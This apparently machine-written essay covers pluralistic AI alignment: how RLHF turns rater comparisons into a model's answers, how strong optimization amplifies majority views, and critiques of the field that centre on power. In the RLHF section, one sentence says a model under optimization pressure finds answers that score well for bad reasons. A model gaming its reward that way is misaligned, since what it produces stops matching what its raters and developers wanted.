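# Power differences between groups in pluralistic AI alignment: critiques and replies

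## How pluralistic alignment decides whose views a model reflects

Pluralistic alignment is the attempt to build AI systems that represent many human values and perspectives instead of a single averaged preference. It is part of AI alignment, the wider effort to make AI systems act as people intend. Most work on pluralistic alignment concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Critics drawing on critical theory, feminist philosophy and decolonial scholarship object that it treats social groups as differing in opinion and overlooks that they also differ in power. Whether these critics are right depends a good deal on how a model comes to reflect anyone's views and who makes the choices in that process.

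### Training on human preferences

Developers first train a language model to predict what comes next in an enormous body of writing. At that stage, it continues a text more readily than it answers a question. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives the example of a model that received the start of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. It supplied George W. Bush's name, then continued with governors, executive orders and fragments of calendar data. A model with further training gave only his name and the dates of his two terms.

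Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, did much to produce that change. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used it to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT. Contractors first wrote good answers to some of about 13,000 prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. Raters (people a developer pays or invites to judge outputs, also called annotators or labelers) then ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt. The researchers trained a separate "reward model" on these rankings to score any answer. Finally, the language model wrote answers to about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and training made high-scoring answers more likely. Raters preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT to those of a GPT-3 more than a hundred times its size.

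The scores have a definite meaning. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons, the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores, r(A) and r(B):

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

If two answers have equal scores, raters are equally likely to choose either one, and a gap of 1 means they choose the higher-scoring answer about 73% of the time. Developers fit the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. Each answer to a prompt gets one score, whoever the raters were. If raters disagree, the gap between the scores shrinks, but the scores don't show who disagreed.

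Training for reward alone tends to go wrong, because the reward model only approximates what raters like, and a language model under enough pressure will find answers that score well for bad reasons. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, a device already present in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). Training then maximizes

average reward − β × distance from the starting model

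where the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another, and β is a number that the developer picks. A large β keeps the model close to where it began, and a small β leaves it freer to chase reward. Lambert derives the exact solution, in which the probability of each answer is proportional to

(its probability under the starting model) × exp(reward / β)

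If the starting model gives two answers equally often and their scores differ by 1, the optimal model gives the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time when β is 1 and 98% of the time when β is 0.25. Actual training only approximates this optimum, but a lower β still shifts the model further toward the higher-scoring answer.

RLHF is now one part of a longer training process that also uses tasks with checkable answers and feedback from other AI models. Some newer methods skip the separate reward model and train directly on raters' comparisons. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, still describes RLHF as the dominant way of fitting models to human preferences, and argues that almost everything one can say about its raters also applies to methods that learn from the same kind of data.

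### Three forms of pluralism

Training a model on a single score per answer suits questions on which people mostly agree, but on contested questions it treats their differences as noise. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) calls the result of this one-size-fits-all training a tyranny of the majority, and presents pluralistic alignment as the response. Most of the field uses the definitions in *Position* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024), which distinguishes three things that a "pluralistic" model might do.

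The current dispute over Quebec's Bill 21 makes the differences easier to see. The law, introduced in 2019, forbids public school teachers, police officers, government lawyers and some other public officials to wear religious symbols at work, such as hijabs, turbans, kippahs and crosses. *Canada’s Supreme Court upholds muslim headscarf ban in landmark ruling* (Percival, 2026) reports that the provincial government calls the law necessary to separate religion and state, while opponents argue that it falls hardest on Muslim women and forces some of them to choose between their beliefs and their careers. The court upheld most of the law on 27 November 2026, according to ABC News' *Canada’s Supreme Court largely upholds Quebec ban on religious symbols* (2026). The ruling concerns what a province may do, so it does not settle what people think employers should be allowed to do.

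So imagine that a user asks a model whether employers may ban religious dress, and that a survey has found 55% in favour of bans for staff in positions of authority, 30% against any ban, and 15% in favour only where safety requires it. (The figures are invented.)

An Overton-pluralistic model presents every reasonable answer to a question and no others. Sorensen and colleagues call an answer correct if someone can conclusively verify it or if the overwhelming majority of people, across backgrounds, would agree with it. An answer is merely reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if it is "one with which significant swaths of the population would agree". The reasonable answers make up the Overton window, a political science term for the range of ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time. Here the model would present all three positions, including the one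 that 15% hold. The definition does not specify how much space each position should get or what order they should come in.

Steerable pluralism means that someone can direct a model to answer faithfully from a chosen perspective, which may be a value, a school of thought or a group of people. If the user asks for the view of a strict secularist, the model should defend the ban on secularist grounds. Groups are harder to represent because their members can disagree, whereas a philosophical framework may allow only one faithful answer to a question, as Sorensen and colleagues note. Some Muslim women in Quebec might support a limited ban, and a model that gave a single "Muslim woman's answer" would misreport them.

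A model has distributional pluralism with respect to a particular population if it gives each answer as often as that population would. If asked the question a thousand times, it should favour bans for staff in authority about 550 times, reject all bans about 300 times and make the safety exception about 150 times. Any one user sees only one answer. "A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment" (2024) recommends this form mainly for simulating or studying a population, such as testing a survey before running it, and says it is poorly suited to a customer-support system. The paper adds that one model may be unable to satisfy all three definitions at once.

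They also tested whether ordinary alignment training works against distributional pluralism. They compared how several families of models, before and after such training, and people in Japan, the United States and Germany answered multiple-choice opinion questions. They measured the difference by Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero when two distributions match. For Google's Gemma, the distance from American answers rose from 0.36 to 0.52 and the distance from Japanese answers from 0.33 to 0.51. The distances also rose for every other family on these questions, though GPT-3's barely did for two of the three countries. On a separate personality questionnaire, GPT-3 moved closer to the human answers, but the authors advised caution about this result because OpenAI no longer offered the original models. The evidence covers a few models from 2023 and early 2024 and two question sets, which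 is enough to show that the problem was real in those models but gives little indication of how large it is now.

### Four places where someone decides

These definitions leave open whose views count. A developer or researcher decides this by choosing a population, recruiting raters, aggregating their judgments, and setting the limits of what is reasonable.

The reference population is the set of people whose views a model is meant to match or cover. For the question about religious dress, it could be Quebec, Canada, everyone who uses the model, or teachers who wear a headscarf, and each would yield different percentages. Sorensen and colleagues ask who the population should be for a general product like ChatGPT but leave the question open. In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of 70 works, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) insist on separating this choice from the choice among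 the three forms, because a model can match a population overall while misrepresenting every group in it. In their example, two groups of equal size choose option A with probability 0.8 and 0.2. A model that swaps the two groups still chooses A half the time overall, which is correct, but it is off by 60 percentage points for each group. Among the works they examined that named both a form of pluralism and a measured population, none on Overton pluralism looked at a subgroup or at countries separately. Research on the range of reasonable views has so far mostly studied that range within a public treated as a single group.

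Developers decide whose judgments shape a model when they recruit people to rate its outputs. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, choosing them partly for sensitivity to the preferences of different demographic groups and partly for agreement with the researchers' own labels. Most were English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, and over 96% of the data was in English. A group this small may well include nobody who has had to choose between wearing a headscarf and having a job. The researchers also wrote the instructions and answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. They acknowledged that they had aligned the model to the contractors' preferences and their own, and they did not claim that either group was the right source.

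The right choice of raters depends on their role, and Coyne separates three possible roles. If raters extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for, they should be people who will agree with the designers. If they supply evidence, they need relevant knowledge or experience, or else must together form a fair sample of community opinion. If they have some authority to decide on the public's behalf, they should be a random or representative sample of it. Selecting raters for their agreement with researchers fits only the first role. Even a varied team may not give varied judgments, because raters under pressure tend to put what they think the client expects ahead of their own view, as Peter and Devlin (2025) point out in *Decentralising LLM Alignment*.

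Aggregation turns many judgments into one training signal. InstructGPT's raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time, but to save money, most comparisons went to only one contractor, so the data usually doesn't show whether a second would have disagreed. When several people judge the same item, designers can use either the majority's verdict or the percentage on each side. Some rules give a majority more influence than its share, while others can give a minority more. Sorensen and colleagues describe a "jury" in which each member has their own score for an answer. Their formulas for combining these scores range from the plain average to the score of the least satisfied juror alone. Ouyang and colleagues had already suggested that raters from a minority group might deserve extra weight when a text affects that group disproportionately.

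What counts as reasonable matters most for Overton pluralism. One procedure in the 2024 paper is to survey a population, group similar answers and keep those with a minimum level of support. The phrase "significant swaths" doesn't specify that minimum. With the invented figures above, the safety-only position passes a 10% threshold but not a 20% one. The definition also allows "additional top-down restrictions", such as safety rules, which could exclude a view that many people hold. Steerable pluralism needs a similar boundary, since someone must decide which perspectives users may not request.

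### What the 2024 authors conceded, and what critics add

Sorensen and colleagues acknowledged several of these difficulties themselves. A badly drawn window of reasonableness can produce false balance, in which a model presents a weak position as equal to a strong one. They proposed that models report how much support or certainty each answer has, and admitted that the models of the time did this poorly. They listed the "proportional nature" of distributional pluralism as a limitation, because a model will repeat common opinions more often even when they are harmful, though a window of reasonableness might reduce the damage. They also noted that steering by broad categories risks stereotypes. Citing the feminist theorist Donna Haraway, they wrote that pluralism "may never be completely neutral", but they thought it could still be a fairer way to respond. They said they aimed to make explicit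 the choice of whom to align to, and that they were not making that choice.

Their paper discusses power mostly in passing. They observe, for example, that under-represented users of online communities sometimes face extra harassment, and suggest that moderation systems could follow a jury that features those users. But the three definitions refer to evidence, chosen perspectives and how many people hold a view, and not to a group's influence over institutions or over what is considered normal, which is the omission the critics start from.

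Critics argue that inequality shapes the opinions people hold, so a model that copies the distribution of opinion in an unequal society will, as Ratto, Moturu and Silver (2026) warn in *Socially Grounded Agentic AI*, reproduce its biases and exclusions. They also argue that the range of views considered "reasonable" depends on who has been heard. Limiting a model to that range can therefore silence the marginalized viewpoints that *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes as falling outside mainstream acceptability. Finally, they argue that treating groups with unequal power even-handedly helps the stronger one. *Apolitical Intelligence?* (2023), a feminist audit of the AI model Delphi, made a related, earlier challenge to neutral answers.

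## The difference between a small group and a group without power

The word "minority" can mean a group with few members or a group with little power. Muslim women in Quebec are a minority in both senses, so the distinction matters little in the case of Bill 21. But women as a whole can have little power despite being about half of most populations, and white South Africans ruled under apartheid despite being a small part of theirs. If even-handed treatment helps the stronger group, as the critics believe, someone has to work out which group is stronger, and population figures aren't always enough to do that.

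### Numbers, voice and resources

Groups can differ in at least four relevant ways. Population share is a group's percentage of the reference population. Rater share is its percentage of the raters. Discursive power is the ability to affect which views people voice, hear and treat as reasonable. Material disadvantage means having less money, security or access to services than others.

A census gives a group's share of the population, and a developer's hiring records may give its share of the raters, but discursive power has no agreed unit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005) quotes the philosopher Marilyn Frye, who thought that the powerful "normally determine what is said and sayable". In Frye's example, if the US Secretary of Defense calls something a peace negotiation, it counts as one. A researcher could look for this ability in who owns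 newspapers or in whose testimony officials believe, and the two measures might give different answers.

A group can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. For example, InstructGPT's contractors in Southeast Asia did some of the rating but followed the researchers' instructions. Face recognition software worked badly for women despite their share of the population. Stinson (2022), in *Fuck the Algorithm*, reports that programs that judge gender from photographs were an order of magnitude less accurate for Black women than for white men. The training photographs showed mostly white men, which Stinson attributes to the lack of diversity in computer science departments and to where in the world research opportunities are.

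Small size can cause problems for a group regardless of its power. Developers often train a system to be as accurate as possible on average, and the largest group contributes most to that average. Stinson illustrates this with *k*-means, a basic method for sorting data into a chosen number of clusters. It places a centre in each cluster to minimise the total distance between the points and their centres. Suppose that 450 people stand at position 0 on a line, 450 at position 10 and 10 at position 30, and that there are two centres to place. Centres at 0 and 10 leave a total distance of 200, all of it from the ten people at position 30. If those ten get their own centre, the other 900 have to share one, and the total rises to 4,500. The method therefore treats the small group as outliers, and it would do the same if the points represented stars, because the result depends only on how many points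 there are and where they lie.

Stinson borrows a test from the philosophers Liao and Huebner for when such a bias becomes oppressive. The bias must run in the same direction as an existing system of oppression, result from that system and help to keep it going. Stinson imagines a recommender system that under-recommends films by and for minorities because its mostly white, male, middle-class designers never noticed the problem. Low viewing figures then make the next film harder to fund. A system that under-recommends harpsichord recordings may serve its small audience just as badly, but its bias would not count as oppressive under this test.

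### What critics mean by power

Critics can draw on the American political philosopher Iris Marion Young for an account of oppression. In *Five Faces of Oppression*, a reprinted essay whose argument dates from around 1990, Young (2014) moves the word away from its older meaning of rule by a tyrant. In Young's sense, oppression can arise in a well-intentioned liberal society without anyone intending it, through ordinary practices such as habits, stereotypes, markets and office hierarchies. An oppressed group need not have an oppressor, though Young holds that some other group is always privileged in relation to it.

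Young distinguishes five forms of oppression, any of which is enough:

- exploitation, in which the results of one group's labour go to benefit another
- marginalization, or exclusion from useful participation in social life
- powerlessness, the position of people who must take orders and can rarely give them
- cultural imperialism
- violence directed at people because of their group

None of Young's five forms of oppression depends on a group's size. Nonprofessional workers, whom she considers powerless, are a very large group in any industrial economy. Oppressed people are not always poor, either. Many old people have enough to live on comfortably but are still shut out of most activities that society values.

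Cultural imperialism is the form of oppression most directly relevant to language models. Critical Legal Thinking's *Iris Marion Young’s Five Faces of Oppression* (2023) quotes Young's definition, the "universalization of a dominant group's experience and culture, and its establishment as the norm". Other groups are then stereotyped as different, yet their own experience goes unseen. A woman who wears a headscarf might find a lot of public debate about what her headscarf means to other people and little about why she wears it. A model could match the distribution of opinion in Quebec exactly and still reproduce that imbalance.

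Critics disagree about whether power can be distributed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the liberal feminist Susan Moller Okin listed it among the goods that husbands and wives divide unfairly. Young instead saw power as a relation that exists only in continuing interactions. Giving a group's ratings more weight gives the group some power on Okin's view, but it may change little on Young's, because the same company still writes the questions and can change the weights back.

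Young drew partly on the French philosopher Michel Foucault, who looked for power less in rulers than in schools, hospitals and administrative offices, including humane ones. Foucault used the term "power/knowledge" to describe how institutions that manage people also produce the accepted knowledge about them, and then use that knowledge to manage them. Young describes welfare agencies that define their clients' needs using social science, while the clients have no recognized right to say what is good for them. A clearer case is software that predicts crime from past arrests, which LaCroix (2026) discusses in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*. Arrest records reflect where the police have been more than where crime happens, so the program sends officers back to heavily policed areas, where they make more arrests. The next version of the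 program then treats those arrests as evidence of crime there.

Opinion surveys could have a milder version of the same problem. Whatever the results, a question about "religious symbols" describes the headscarf in someone else's words, and some wearers reject that description because they regard wearing the headscarf as a duty. Foucault's approach helps reveal power in places that look neutral, but it treats power as present almost everywhere, so it is less useful for deciding which of two groups has more.

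The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu divided social life into fields such as medicine, law and education, each with its own struggles over what is legitimate. People's positions in a field depend on their money, cultural standing and connections, and some positions carry more authority to define valid knowledge. For example, a specialist's statement that a pain is not urgent counts as a medical judgment, but if the patient says it is urgent, the specialist may record that as a complaint.

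Ratto and colleagues apply this idea to distributional pluralism. They ask what positions in a field the people who hold a view occupy and how those positions came about, as well as how many people hold the view. They propose three design changes. The system would send a request to models or agents associated with the relevant social positions, combine the answers using weights that depend on expertise, equity and institutional role as well as on how common each view is, and show users which populations and sources contributed. They describe the weights as policy choices that statistics cannot settle. They have not yet built or tested the system.

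Expertise and equity can conflict, though. Weighting by expertise gives more influence to people who already have authority in the field, and weighting by equity is supposed to correct for that authority. In the paper's example, a patient with worsening pain asks a scheduling assistant whether to wait six weeks for a specialist, and cannot afford more time off work. Clinical risk may take priority, the clinic's policies limit the options, and the patient's circumstances influence the choice among those that remain. This is probably sensible medicine, but it leaves the order of authority in the clinic mostly unchanged.

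### Where size and power come apart

A developer could easily recruit a team of raters that is half women. Young would still count women as an oppressed group, partly because they do so much unpaid or poorly paid care work for the benefit of men. The legal theorist Catharine MacKinnon went further and defined women as a sex by their powerlessness, and other feminists objected that this denies women any political agency. The category also hides differences among women, since a team that is half women may include many lawyers and no cleaners. Kimberlé Crenshaw, another legal theorist, argued that looking at sex alone favours the perspective of women who are privileged by race or class.

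White South Africans were about a fifth of the population when apartheid began in 1948, but they controlled parliament, the army and most of the land. Equal weight for every adult would have put the Black majority in charge, so the critics' claim that weighting by population share favours dominant groups is wrong in this case. The claim holds only where the dominant group is also the largest. A critic could reply that censorship and segregated schooling affected what people were able to say, but changing the weights would not fix that problem in the opinions a survey would have collected.

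The very rich make up a tiny share of the population and presumably of the paid raters who evaluate chatbot answers, but they can buy newspapers or own the company that trains the model. LaCroix separates the people who build, deploy, use or profit from an AI system from those it affects, and attributes much of the first group's power to its control over information. Developers and firms know how the system works and can change its objectives, while the people affected often can't inspect it or challenge its decisions. By that standard, owners' low share of raters is almost no evidence of how much power they have.

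A small extremist movement, such as a few thousand people who want to expel all immigrants, is a harder case. They have little influence over institutions, no respectable newspaper will print their views, and many of them may be poor. They count as marginalized if having less than equal influence is enough. Young partly solves this problem by distinguishing social groups from associations. People join an association with their identities already formed, but they find themselves in a social group, which helps form their identities. The distinction is still blurry, because Young lists churches as associations and Roman Catholics as a social group.

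It seems better to ask why a group is ignored. Excluding a group for what it proposes to do to others is different from excluding it for who its members are. Ratto and colleagues accept that a system need not give equal weight to harmful or oppressive perspectives, provided it states what it has excluded and under which rule. Someone must still decide what counts as harmful, and the same problem arises in defining the reasonable range.

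A group's power also depends on where its members live. Muslims are the dominant group in Pakistan, while Myanmar's army has driven hundreds of thousands of Rohingya, most of them Muslim, out of the country. A model with users in both countries cannot assign "Muslims" a single level of power. Power can also change over time. Young considered Roman Catholics in the United States a distinct group that was no longer oppressed.

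Protecting small groups and protecting subordinated groups are therefore different aims, and a method that achieves one can fail at the other. Suppose a developer protects small groups in the simplest way, by giving every group equal weight whatever its size. This changes almost nothing between women and men, whose numbers are nearly equal, but it greatly increases the influence of the very rich and of extremists, who are few. In apartheid South Africa, officials sorted the population into four racial categories. Equal weight for each would have cut the Black African share from about two-thirds to a quarter and raised the white share from about a fifth to a quarter. The result also depends on who defines the categories.

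A method that helps only subordinated groups can fail in the opposite way. It does nothing for people who are few and unusual but not subordinated, and a system trained for average accuracy will continue to serve them badly. The method also requires someone to judge which groups are subordinated, and people will dispute that judgment more than they dispute a count of a group's members.

### Are groups owed anything?

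Many liberals would reject both aims, because they think representation is owed to individuals. The philosopher George Sher, whom Young quotes, argued that there are as many groups as there are combinations of people, so giving special attention to race and sex but not to other groupings would be "mere favoritism". A related argument is that oppression begins when people classify one another, so the cure is to stop classifying. For AI, this would mean giving each person's view equal weight and not recording anyone's race or religion.

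Young replied that Sher had confused social groups with aggregates, which are arbitrary classifications such as people with the same eye colour or make of car. Black Americans are a group more because of a shared history, social status and sense of identity than because of skin colour. Individuals cannot always opt out of a group. The authorities in Vichy France singled out Jews who were so assimilated that they had no specifically Jewish identity, which led those people to see themselves as a group. But official registers of Jews also made the persecution easier, which is a good reason to be wary of any database that labels raters by religion.

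A liberal can accept part of Young's reply without giving up individualism. Wu and Bodhwani point out that a model can match a population overall and still misrepresent the groups in it. Anyone who cares about the individuals in those groups therefore has a reason to check the results for each group. Doing so demands less than guaranteeing each group a share of influence, which Young's theory does not clearly support. Young thought that groups are fluid and cut across one another, and that their members have no common nature, so a fixed share for women would leave open which women's views should fill it.

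## How weighting by share enlarges the majority's part

Even when a developer gives each person's view equal weight, a group's influence often isn't proportional to its size. The possible reasons are easy to confuse.

Skewed recruitment means that a group's share of the raters differs from its share of the population. If Muslims are 5% of a reference population but 1% of the raters, they have lost most of their influence before training starts. Proportional reproduction means that the raters are a fair sample and the model gives each answer as often as the raters prefer it, so the majority's answer appears most often. Amplification means that the model gives the majority's answer more often than the raters prefer it. For example, an answer that 80% of raters prefer might appear 99% of the time.

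A developer can correct skewed recruitment by hiring different people. But even a perfect sample would not prevent amplification, because amplification happens during training. People who think each person should count equally will say that proportional reproduction needs no correction.

### Eighty raters against twenty

Suppose 100 raters compare two answers to the question of whether employers may ban religious dress. Answer A defends a ban and answer B opposes one. Eighty raters prefer A and twenty prefer B.

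The Bradley–Terry scores represent this split exactly. Odds of 4 to 1 correspond to a score gap of ln 4, or about 1.39, so at this stage the majority's part is no larger than its share.

The gain comes in the next step, when the developer trains the language model to earn high scores. By Lambert's formula, with β again setting the penalty for moving away from the starting model, and with exp(gap) equal to 4,

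odds of A to B after training = odds before training × 4^(1/β)

If the starting model gives both answers equally often, the trained model gives A this often:

| β | 80 of 100 raters prefer A | 51 of 100 raters prefer A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 51% |
| 0.5 | 94% | 52% |
| 0.1 | 99.9999% | 60% |
| 0.01 | almost exactly 100% | 98% |

With β at 1, the model matches the raters, which is distributional pluralism. With β at 0.1, the odds against the twenty raters' preferred answer are about a million to one. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, prove the general result and report that developers typically choose a β between 0.01 and 0.1. Their proof also covers direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method that skips the separate reward model. The majority's amplification therefore comes from strong optimization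 rather than from proportional matching.

Setting β to 1 does not fully solve the problem, because the result also depends on the starting model. If that model already gives A 80% of the time, perhaps because most of the writing it learned from supports bans, training at β = 1 raises this to 94%, in effect counting the same majority twice. If the starting model gives B 99% of the time, the same training leaves A at only 4%, even though eighty raters preferred it.

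Amplification also makes small errors in recruitment much more serious. Suppose that 55% of the public prefers B, but only 45% of the developer's raters do. With an even start, the model gives B 45% of the time instead of 55% at β = 1, and 12% instead of 88% at β = 0.1.

All this assumes that the twenty raters consistently disagree with the majority, since amplification wrongs a group only if its members do. The Bradley–Terry model cannot distinguish eighty people who always prefer A and twenty who always prefer B from a hundred people who each pick A four times out of five. In the second case the raters are inconsistent but there is no minority, so giving A nearly every time is a sensible way to remove the errors. Such inconsistency is a real possibility. Slocum and colleagues note that raters disagreed 37% of the time in the dataset they used, and that other researchers attribute much of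 this to random noise.

The eighty raters may also find B acceptable. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) examined 321 cases in which raters could select more than one answer, and selecting several was most common. Keeping only the majority's winner discarded some answers that most raters had also supported. The sample is small, but it suggests that asking people to pick one answer can make a population look more divided than it is, and training then widens that division.

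### What the theorems assume

In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) show that if slightly more than half of the raters prefer one answer and the rest prefer another, RLHF without the β penalty gives the majority's answer every time. So does Nash learning from human feedback, an alternative that looks for a model whose answers no other model's answers would beat in a vote among the raters. If a few raters change sides, the model switches from always giving the first answer to never giving it.

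The result depends on leaving out the penalty. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) likewise states that without the penalty, the highest-scoring answer gets all the probability, however many answers there are. Developers normally keep some penalty, and the table above shows how much difference that makes. At β = 0.1, a majority of 51% gets 60% of the answers, which is more than its share but far from all of them. Kim and colleagues also assume that every rater can rank all the options without ties.

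They then define the proportionality they would like to see. A group, for this purpose, is everyone who ranks the same answer first. Their axiom requires that for every group,

how often the model gives the group's favourite answer / the group's share of raters ≥ α

where α is a number above 0 and at most 1, which may vary with the raters' rankings. An α of 1 means exact proportionality. An α of 0.1 would let a group with 20% of the raters see its favourite only 2% of the time, so the axiom can be very undemanding. RLHF without the penalty still fails it, because the losing group's favourite never appears.

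The axiom also has limits. It counts only first choices, so a compromise that everyone could accept gets no weight unless someone ranks it first. It also groups people by opinion, so Muslim women in Quebec would probably be spread over several groups.

Paired comparisons alone also can't guarantee exact proportionality. In one hypothetical town, half the people rank a full ban first, a limited ban second and no ban last, and the other half rank them in reverse. In a second town, half rank a limited ban first, a full ban second and no ban last, and the other half rank them in reverse. Every comparison of two options splits 50–50 in both towns, yet half the people in the first town rank a full ban first and nobody in the second does. A developer who sees only the comparisons can't tell which town the raters came from.

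Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, prove a result about using one reward model for several groups. Such a model learns the average of the groups' preferences, weighted by each group's share. In the 80/20 example, the average gives A an 80% chance of winning a comparison. Members of the majority would always choose A and members of the minority never would, so the model's error for each group is one minus that group's share, which is 20 percentage points for the majority and 80 for the minority.

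Their lemma puts a similar floor under the error in more realistic cases:

distance between the shared reward and the group's own reward ≥ ε × (1 − group's share of the feedback) / (4D)

Here ε measures how much the group's preferences stand out from everyone else's, and D is an upper limit on the size of the numbers the reward model uses to represent an answer. Another theorem extends the result to the finished language model, where the floor also rises as β falls. The proofs assume that the reward is a weighted sum of an answer's features and that feedback is unlimited. They also require ε to be positive, meaning that the group must differ from some other group more than any of the remaining groups do. The result therefore does not cover a small group whose preferences resemble other people's.

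Chakraborty and colleagues rightly call this an impossibility result, because no single reward can fit people who want opposite things. But the misfit comes from averaging and does not require amplification. A model that reproduced the 80/20 split perfectly would still fit the 20 percent poorly, and a single reward would fit two groups of equal size equally badly. The theorem is therefore a better argument against proportional reproduction than against strong optimization. The minimum misfit it establishes also depends on a group's share of the feedback, so recruiting fewer members of a group raises that minimum for them.

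### What changes when the raters change

There is little doubt that the raters behind many models have been unrepresentative. *The Complexity of Perfect AI Alignment* (2025), a position paper, puts the number behind current systems on the order of a thousand, mostly from Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic countries. It is less clear how much a different set of raters would change a model.

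Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, provide the most direct test. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, who rated answers to questions about gender for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities, giving 27,375 ratings. Raters disagreed on about 85% of the answers that several people had rated. Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them 27% higher for emotional awareness than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44% higher than white participants did.

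The researchers then trained separate versions of seven models on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups. Models trained on women's ratings scored about 3.5 percentage points lower on toxicity than those trained on men's. Training on ratings from liberal rather than conservative raters, or from white rather than Black raters, raised emotional awareness by about 5 points. The effects were modest but appeared across the models, and the design separates the effect of who the raters were from the effect of how many there were.

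The word "raised" needs some caution, though, because another AI model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the trained models' answers. Its scores agreed with human experts 85% of the time. Black participants had judged emotional awareness more generously than white participants, so they might score the models trained on their own ratings higher than GPT-4o-mini did. The experiment shows that changing the raters changes the model, but deciding which version is better requires choosing someone's standard.

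Ali and colleagues also compared ways of handling disagreement among raters. Training on every rating reduced toxicity by 0.242 on their scale, compared with 0.158 for training on the majority's verdict. Having more training examples could explain part of the difference but is probably not the main reason, because training on the average rating, which also leaves one rating per answer, achieved a reduction of 0.229. Full consensus, which kept only the answers on which all raters agreed, achieved just 0.039. A majority vote discards information that affects the model, even before any optimization.

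### Does amplification happen in practice?

Chakraborty and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small early language model, on film reviews with simulated raters, 80% of whom wanted positive reviews and 20% of whom wanted short ones. The trained model wrote very positive reviews but did not keep them short. In a second experiment, they changed the ratio between two simulated groups with different tastes and measured how often a reward model correctly predicted each group's choices. With equal numbers, it was right about 67% of the time for one group and 70% for the other. When the first group was twice as large, the figures were 73% and 49%, and at ten to one they were 72% and 42%. Most of the drop in accuracy for the smaller group had therefore occurred by two to one, and at both unequal ratios the model predicted that group's choices less accurately than guessing, which would be right half the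 time.

These tests used artificial groups with deliberately different wishes. Kim and colleagues used real film rankings from 1,297 people and found that RLHF without the penalty gave at least one group's favourite film no chance, as their theory predicts. The results with language models were more mixed. On an artificial task about favourite colours, DPO again left the worst-served group with essentially nothing. On ordinary instructions, where GPT-4.1 simulated groups that wanted different writing styles, the worst-served group still got about 38% of its proportional share.

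The best evidence on political and social opinions comes from *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers chose US survey questions on which two groups' most common answers differed, such as Democrats and Republicans, or college graduates and people with a high school education or less. They trained three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on eleven mixtures of the two groups' answers, with one group's share ranging from 0% to 100%. They also compared five sequences of training methods, then tested the models on reworded versions of the questions.

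On questions covered in training, every model overstated the majority's share. The average overstatement was between 11 and 14 percentage points in eight of the nine combinations of model and type of group, and 5.5 points in the other. A model trained on a 90% majority can overstate it by at most 10 points, and across the mixtures included in the averages, the largest possible figure was 25. The models were therefore roughly halfway between matching the mixture and giving only the majority's answer. They favoured Democrats when most of the training answers were Democratic and Republicans when most were Republican.

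On questions the training had not covered, the models usually favoured the larger side less than the mixture would suggest. Developers can't anticipate every contested question, so amplification may be weaker in ordinary use than on topics they deliberately train for. Letting a model reason before answering also brought its answers close to the original proportions.

The results don't fit the formula with β neatly. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model only imitates sample answers, also amplified the majority, although the formula gives no reason to expect this. Sequences that ended with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several sampled answers to the same prompt, amplified it least, even though Liu and colleagues had set GRPO's penalty to zero, which in theory should amplify it most. They suggest that GRPO has little left to learn from when nearly all the samples are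 the same. The formula describes where training would end if it ran to completion, but real training often stops well before that. The formula is therefore better at predicting the direction of the pressure on minority answers than how far a particular model has moved.

### Whose opinions models match now

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues made the standard early measurement in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), which compared models' answers with those of 60 US demographic groups on 1,498 Pew Research Center survey questions. According to the summary in *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), the match varied with education, religion and socioeconomic status, and OpenAI's instruction-tuned models were closer to the demographic groups that its annotators came from. Skewed recruitment of annotators would produce this pattern, but so could other parts of training, such as the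 instructions given to raters. The bias may enter early, since *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) found that reward models also consistently favour some groups' opinions on the same questions and tend to rank the groups in a similar order.

Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026) made a similar comparison in Europe in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*. They asked ten commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Mistral 47 questions about values and opinions, and compared the answers with those of 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel. The models included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, both since overtaken by newer models. A score of 1 would mean that a model and a person gave identical answers to every question that all the models answered.

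The models matched the answers of richer and better-educated people more closely. People who felt most comfortable on their household income scored 0.0385 higher than those who struggled most. Muslims had the lowest scores of any social group, 0.035 below average, and Protestants scored about 0.05 higher than Muslims and Eastern Orthodox Christians. The largest gap was between countries, with Sweden almost 0.09 ahead of Bulgaria. Being one step apart on a five-point question lowers the score by 0.2, so the income gap is about a fifth of a step per question, which is small for any one answer but consistent across many.

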